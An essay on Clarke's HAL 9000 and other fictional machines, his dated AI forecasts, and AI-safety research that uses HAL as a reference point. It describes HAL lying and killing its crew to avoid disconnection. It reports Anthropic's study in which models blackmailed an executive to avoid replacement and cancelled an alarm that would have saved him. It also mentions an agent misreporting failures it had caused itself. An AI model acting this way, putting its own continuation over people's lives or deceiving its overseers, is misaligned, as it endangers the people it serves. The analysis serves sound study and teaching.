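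Clarke made these conflicting orders more explicit in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), where HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, investigates the disaster. The builders designed HAL for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", but officials then ordered it to conceal something. The two requirements clash only while Bowman or Poole is there to ask a question. If both men die, HAL has nobody to inform or deceive, so it obeys both orders. HAL can also complete the mission without a crew, and the instructions, as Clarke describes them, give no weight to the astronauts' lives.

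Clarke's explanation that conflicting orders caused HAL's breakdown is neat, but it leaves a good deal out. The three sleepers had trained separately and already knew the mission's purpose, so HAL had no secret to keep from them. Killing them makes sense as self-defence, because they could have helped Bowman disconnect HAL, but the conflicting orders did not require it. HAL could also have told Mission Control that it was unable to carry out both orders. Instead, according to *2010*, it invented the antenna fault to cut the link. This was a large lie from a computer that supposedly broke down because it could not bear to lie, and Clarke adds only that lying made its condition worse. His name for the condition, a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop", is a joke about self-reference and one-sided surfaces, and does not explain why a contradiction should produce paranoia rather than an error message.

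Kubrick's explanation and Clarke's are compatible. The secret can account for HAL's first mistake, wounded pride for his refusal to admit it, and fear of disconnection for the killings. The notes of October 1965 already include both "The Lie" and "Fear of Erasure", so Clarke did not invent the secret's role years later to tidy up the plot. According to *The Myth of Progress* by the historian Robert Poole (2018), Clarke and Kubrick finished the main revision of the novel in April 1966, after Kubrick had filmed many of the space scenes. The finished film keeps a trace of the secret's role. As The Take points out, HAL reports the false fault straight after asking about the secrecy.

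The twin computer on Earth also supports Clarke's view. It has the same design as HAL but no crew to deceive, and it diagnoses the unit correctly. That suggests HAL failed because of its orders rather than its hardware, although Kubrick could reply that nobody had yet caught the twin in a mistake.

Peter Hyams's film of *2010* (1984) blames the government. Chandra says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie". *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, an online study of computers on screen, quotes this line and observes that audiences who had lived through the 1970s would have found the explanation plausible. But it understates Chandra's responsibility, because HAL's makers gave the computer sole control of the crew's air and no firm rule against shutting that air off.

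### What Asimov's laws would have done

Socrates had such a rule. In the discarded chapter, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics hang on the laboratory wall, with cartoons. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

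The ranking of Asimov's laws matters more than the individual laws. HAL's instructions to report truthfully and to keep the secret are both human orders, so they would rank below the crew's safety, and HAL could not kill the crew to reconcile them. HAL would also have to accept disconnection, because a robot's survival comes last. Clarke had written a test of this ranking himself in 1964, in which Socrates refuses a human's order to cut off Kaminski's oxygen. In the finished story, HAL kills a hibernating astronaut named Kaminski without being ordered to.

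Asimov's robots can break down even when they follow his laws. In his story "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people comforting falsehoods because the truth would hurt their feelings, which it counts as injury. It breaks down when every possible answer will hurt somebody. The robot faces much the same problem as HAL, but it doesn't physically harm anyone before it collapses.

The laws also depend on a machine's ability to recognise harm. Forster admits to the congressmen that it may sometimes be hard to decide whether an act breaks a law, and that a robot policeman would need different instructions from a robot nurse. The test his machine passes is an easy one, because depriving a man of oxygen obviously harms him.

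### HAL's second chance

In *2010* Chandra reactivates HAL aboard the abandoned ship. The astronauts who have come to investigate must leave in a hurry, and to escape they need HAL to fire the engines and stay behind to be destroyed. In the novel Chandra tells HAL the truth about the danger. In the 1984 film the crew lie to HAL at first, but Chandra then tells it everything. HAL does the job willingly in both versions.

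The same machine behaves well when its instructions are honest, even when obeying them means its own destruction. This is the closest Clarke comes to an experiment, but he invented both the setup and the result, so it shows what he believed about HAL and is not evidence about real computers.

The aliens preserve HAL as a mind without a body, to keep Bowman company. By *3001* the two have merged into a being called Halman, which helps people disable the monolith with a computer virus. The virus also infects Halman, and its rescuers seal the stored copy in a vault on the Moon. *A Time Odyssey*, a late trilogy that Clarke wrote with Stephen Baxter, reuses the name Athena for one of several artificial minds that stay on humanity's side and help defend the Earth against a solar storm.

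### A telephone network and a rude computer

The machine in "Dial F for Frankenstein" acts without orders from anyone. Every telephone in the world rings at the same moment, and a group of British engineers tries to work out why. The night before, satellites had linked the world's telephone exchanges into one network, with more switches than a brain has neurons. The engineers suspect that the network has woken up and is behaving like a newborn baby, trying out its limbs and looking for food. Its food is electricity, and its limbs include banks, transport and missiles. The engineers think of switching off the satellites too late to stop it.

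Sources date the story to 1961, 1964 or 1965. It appeared in the January 1965 issue of *Playboy*. January issues go on sale in December, which probably explains the 1964 date. The 1961 date looks like a mistake.

The earliest date comes from History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, which also calls the story an inspiration for Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. The site's source for this is a sentence in *The Independent* that reports Berners-Lee crediting the story but doesn't quote him. The claim is believable, since he was nine when the story came out, but it is second-hand. In his memoir *Weaving the Web* (1999), he traces his interest in linked information to a conversation with his father about how brains make connections. The story may have encouraged the same interest, but he can't have learned much about design from it, because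 Clarke's network connects telephone exchanges and the Web connects documents.

The story has aged badly as a forecast. Like Clarke's claim that a brain could fit into a matchbox, it relies on counting switches, and real networks passed his threshold long ago without becoming conscious. It is still more disturbing than *2001* as a story about control. The network has no ill will, and better instructions would not have helped because it never had any. If there is a fault, it lies with the makers, who connected everything to everything else without asking what the whole might do. Clarke's belief that machines would be cooperative is no comfort, since a newborn network that controls missiles can do its damage long before it is intelligent enough to cooperate.

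Clarke had already treated a machine's disobedience as a joke in "The Pacifist" (1956), a tall tale collected in *Tales from the White Hart*. An overbearing general hounds the scientist who is building him a computer for planning wars. The finished machine solves ordinary mathematical problems but prints insults about the general whenever it is given a military one, and the technicians can't find the cause.

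The general thinks the computer is out of control, but it is obeying its programmer. It does exactly what he intended and continues to do so after he has left. The general wrongly assumed that the computer would obey whoever paid for it.

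## Clarke's dated forecasts and HAL's place in the AI-risk debate

Clarke's forecasts about real machines are a fairer test of his judgement than his fiction, where machines could do whatever the plot required, because several of the forecasts gave dates that have now passed. People still quote his three maxims about the possible and the impossible, known as Clarke's laws, to support almost any prediction about technology.

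### What the laws can support

Arsov quotes Clarke's three laws from the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*. The first is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible. The second is that the way to find the limits of the possible is to venture past them. The famous third law is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

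Only the first law bears on whether a forecast is likely to be true, and it only addresses what is possible. A scientist may be right that machines could outthink people and still be wrong by a century about when. The law also supports the optimist whenever two eminent scientists disagree, so it can never count against a forecast. The third law holds that advanced technology may look like magic, but it doesn't follow that anything that would look like magic, such as a perpetual motion machine, can be built.

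Clarke supported the first law with stories of experts who had been wrong about aircraft and rockets. He did not count the experts who called something impossible and were right, so these stories can't show how often such judgements are wrong. One of his favourite examples, in which the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley supposedly called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, was also unreliable. Arsov notes that Woolley was apparently attacking sensational newspaper talk on the subject, and that Clarke later admitted the misquotation.

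In the book's introduction, Clarke wrote, "My only concern is with what, not with when," but elsewhere he gave dates freely.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

Many of the Clarke forecasts people now share online come from "The Knowledge Explosion", an episode of the BBC programme *Horizon*. Giant Freakin Robot's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicted The Future From 1964, And Did Pretty Well* dates the episode to 21 September 1964, and *A British sci-fi writer correctly predicted almost everything about modern living* (Thier, 2024) quotes it at length.

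The forecast of ultraintelligent machines by 2001 comes from Clarke (1970), *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be*, which Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* printed that May. In 1974 he told a reporter from the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, what the reporter's young son would have at home in 2001. The last forecasts in the table come from a *Reader's Digest* timeline of the coming century, which Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* reprints. Kurzweil (2001), in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, reports that Clarke presented much the same timeline to an audience in Massachusetts on 30 November 2001.

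| Date | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1964, BBC | Perhaps within 50 years, a man could run his business from Bali as well as from London | Right, and about on time |
| 1964, BBC | Machines will completely outthink their makers (no date) | True of some tasks, not of all |
| 1968, *Playboy* | A computer will be world chess champion (no date) | Right in substance: Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match |
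| 1968, *Playboy* | Most human skills will be unsaleable long before the late 21st century | Open |
| 1970, Caltech | Within ten years, homes will have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard | Right about the device, much too early |
| 1970, Caltech | Ultraintelligent machines will probably exist by 2001 | Wrong |
| 1974, ABC | By 2001, a home console will handle bank statements and theatre bookings | Right |
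| 2001 timeline | AI reaches human level in 2020 | Wrong on the date |
| 2001 timeline | Work disappears from 2040 | Open |

Clarke's forecasts were best on communications, the field he knew as an engineer, though even there people tend to remember the ones that came true. In the 1964 broadcast, he also expected people to develop intelligent servants from apes, dolphins and whales, and he thought cities would lose their purpose.

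Clarke's dates for machine intelligence varied widely. *Profiles of the Future* ends with a chart of coming inventions, and the forum user tinerj lists some of its dates, including artificial intelligence in 2000 and machines more intelligent than people in 2080. Eight years after the book appeared, Clarke told his Caltech readers to expect ultraintelligent machines by about 2001. In 2001, he pushed even human-level AI back to 2020. The 2080 date may yet prove too cautious, but naming both 2001 and 2080 shows that he did not have much of a method for dating the event.

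The 2020 forecast missed by less than many people would have guessed. The Independent once said that few people would accept a prediction that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2020. That prediction was wrong, since the best language models of 2020 wrote fluent paragraphs but failed at simple reasoning. By November 2026 the question was much closer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with important gaps.

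Clarke's timeline deserves little credit for this, because a forecaster who makes dozens of bold guesses will get a few nearly right. The same list has a commercial device for clean low-temperature nuclear power in 2002, the last coal mine closing in 2006, the end of all nuclear weapons within the decade, and the abolition of existing currencies in 2016. Kurzweil, who admired the entries on intelligent machines, thought the energy ones were at least a decade too early. Clarke did say only that these things *could* happen, and he hoped several would not.

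### Who keeps a job

Clarke's forecast about work deserves more attention because it names the jobs that would survive. In his 1968 essay for Playboy, he wrote that the talents of average and even superior people would become as hard to sell as their muscle power. He made an exception for the handyman, the gardener, the construction worker and the fisherman. Their work requires little data processing, but it demands mobility, dexterity and adaptability because no two tasks are quite the same. Roboticists later made a similar observation, known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Clarke somewhat weakened his point by also predicting that specially bred apes would take most of these jobs.

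Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how far the office half of the forecast has come true. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

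A score of 65% still means a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step.

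The verdict was the same for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

These tasks come from one small research organisation, so they are weak evidence about nurses' or lawyers' work. They do show why a skill can keep its market value while machines do most of the work: somebody has to know which part is wrong. Epoch was still hiring for research, design, product and media in October. Clarke's "long before" the late 21st century leaves plenty of time for this to change, and his order of events looks more accurate than his timing. Mollick's definition of general intelligence explicitly excludes physical work, where the handyman still has the advantage.

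### HAL as a yardstick

In Clarke's novel, HAL becomes operational in Urbana, Illinois, on 12 January 1997 (1992 in the film), which gave computer scientists a date to measure their progress against. David Stork, a specialist in machine perception, edited *HAL's Legacy*, a book with a foreword by Clarke in which experts compare the film with the real state of their fields. According to the abstract of Stork's talk *HAL's Legacy* (1997), the book came out in October 1996, and the experts included Marvin Minsky, Stephen Wolfram and Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers. They asked where the film had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, and whether anyone could build a HAL.

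In January 1997, the Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* reported that the University of Illinois would hold a festival called Cyberfest in HAL's honour that March, and that the local stamp club had prepared a commemorative envelope. The mood was partly rueful, and the article recalled that *Life* magazine had quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

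HAL's chess was his easiest ability to reproduce. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match, then won the rematch in May 1997, four months after HAL's birthday.

Garfinkel (1997) reported in *Happy Birthday, HAL* that commercial speech programs could recognise more than 60,000 words, but only if the speaker paused after each one. He expected machines to reach HAL's level by 2001. His forecast was somewhat early, but ordinary telephones can now recognise continuous speech.

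Stork told Garfinkel that Clarke thought no computer would ever read lips, because a picture of the speaker's face did not carry enough information. Clarke did not want the lip-reading scene in the film, but Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect. In 2016 researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind trained a lip-reading system on BBC television, and it outperformed a professional lip-reader on the same material. Clarke's view was at odds with his own first law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

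In 1997 machines fell furthest short of HAL in common sense. A vision researcher told Garfinkel that he could write a program to spot one particular helmet, but not helmets in general. No machine could therefore have noticed, as HAL does, that Bowman had gone out without his. Douglas Lenat's staff had spent more than a decade typing everyday facts into a program called Cyc, which once classified any nonhuman resident of a house as vermin because nobody had entered facts about pets.

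Current models recognise helmets, know about pets, and can plan and carry out long sequences of actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. HAL's planning goes well beyond that, since HAL runs a spaceship for months. Epoch's results suggest the remaining weakness is judgement in open-ended work.

The experts were less successful at predicting how machines would acquire their knowledge. In his chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett estimated that typing in HAL's knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries, and he thought the only practical alternative was years of learning in a body (republished online by the MIT Press, with an introduction by Stork, as Dennett (2020), *Did HAL Commit Murder?*). He backed Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Instead, engineers trained models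 without bodies on enormous quantities of human writing. Clarke's phrase for HAL's education, the "fleeting weeks of his electronic childhood", is vague, but it is closer to what happened than either method Dennett considered.

### Whom HAL influenced

Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, told the Los Angeles Times that the idea for the robot came to him at a party he gave for HAL on 12 January 1992. Chris Langton, a founder of the study of artificial life, said he was drawn to AI research soon after seeing the film. He was most interested in "the part where he went psychotic", because it convinced him that HAL was conscious. These first-hand accounts are better evidence of influence than the second-hand story about Tim Berners-Lee and Clarke's telephone network.

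Both men wanted to build something like HAL. Langton said he was after a machine that could go so wonderfully mad, and Brooks later became a prominent sceptic about the dangers of AI. Their testimony shows that HAL drew people to the field, but not that Clarke originated the worry about controlling machines, since Wiener and Good had published their warnings before the film came out.

Writers on risk and responsibility who use HAL as an example offer weaker evidence, because they might have reached the same views without it. Their examples show that HAL is a convenient reference that every reader knows. In his introduction to Dennett's chapter, Stork uses the film to ask whether it would be ethical to disconnect a talking robot from a lonely old person's bedside. He expects that, for quite some time, the guilty mind that matters most will belong to a power-hungry human who uses AI.

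Resemblance to HAL is even weaker evidence of Clarke's influence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. When a model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often tried to blackmail him. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alarm that would have saved him. Both scenarios recall HAL in *2001*, but an engineer worried about shutdown could have designed them without seeing the film.

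### Did HAL commit murder?

Dennett's chapter is the most careful use of HAL in this literature. He starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, the guilty mind, which requires a culpable purpose, belief or negligence but not a capacity for remorse. He argues that Deep Blue already had purposes and beliefs of a limited sort, because the best way to predict its moves was to assume it had them. But it could not think about its own thinking, which Dennett considers necessary for moral responsibility. HAL seems to have this ability, since it notices that a situation is new to it and complains that it cannot put certain suspicions out of its mind.

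HAL could therefore be guilty, so Dennett considers possible excuses. HAL may have been insane, if the strain of the mission upset states that work in it much as emotions do in people. Its training may have amounted to brainwashing, though Dennett finds little sign of this beyond HAL's mistake. He thinks the weakest point in Clarke's story is the claim that HAL is both heuristic (guided by rules of thumb) and incapable of error, since rules of thumb save time at the risk of error. He quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

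The third excuse is duress. If Dennett were HAL's defence counsel, he would argue that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than murder, because Bowman only removed memory modules that somebody could put back. HAL may not have known that this was reversible. If it believed it faced something like death, and that the mission would fail without it, it had reasons a human would recognise.

This defence is much stronger for some of the killings than for others. Poole had agreed to disconnect HAL, but the three sleepers had agreed to nothing and could do nothing until somebody woke them. A human defendant who killed three sleeping colleagues as a precaution would not succeed in claiming self-defence. Dennett doesn't dwell on the sleepers. He also doesn't pursue negligence, the third kind of guilty mind in his definition, though it fits the officials who gave HAL its conflicting orders quite well.

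### Fiction as evidence

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay called *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that when he raised the subject, people tended to bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were past cases to learn from. He argued that films aren't evidence of what AI would do, because their authors choose the outcome, and that vivid stories also do harm by drawing attention to one detailed possibility and away from the others.

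The warning applies to HAL. *2001* is not evidence of how likely an AI system is to kill anyone, or of whether conflicting orders would make a real one paranoid. It may also mislead people about what to look for, since a faulty system need not have a calm voice or a fear of death.

An illustration, however, only has to be clear. A teacher can use HAL to explain in a minute why "report everything accurately" and "keep this secret" are dangerous instructions to combine, and the students will remember it. Evidence that real systems behave badly under such instructions must come from experiments such as Anthropic's. Yudkowsky's objection is decisive against citing HAL as proof, but it doesn't apply to using HAL as a teaching example.

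### Fiction as training data

Stories about AI may now affect how AI behaves, because language models learn from text that includes those stories. If most of the AI systems in that text lie and scheme, a model playing the part of an AI might do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*.

They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For a second, they removed most discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of intelligent non-human characters, for which the paper gives "Hal-9000" as an example. Two more models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

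The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
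|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples did modest harm, and none in the unfamiliar scenarios. Adding good examples helped far more than deleting bad ones. The benefit survived the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

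The good examples often show an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Clarke's robot Socrates, which refuses to cut off a sleeping man's oxygen, nearly fits that description. Clarke dropped the scene from *2001* but kept HAL, which kills sleeping crew members.

The experiment cannot show what effect HAL has had on any model, because it tests writing about AI in general. The filter flagged more than 9% of the original training text, and Clarke's work can only be a tiny part of that. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over a long task. Because training was expensive, the researchers did not repeat each run to measure how much the results vary by chance.
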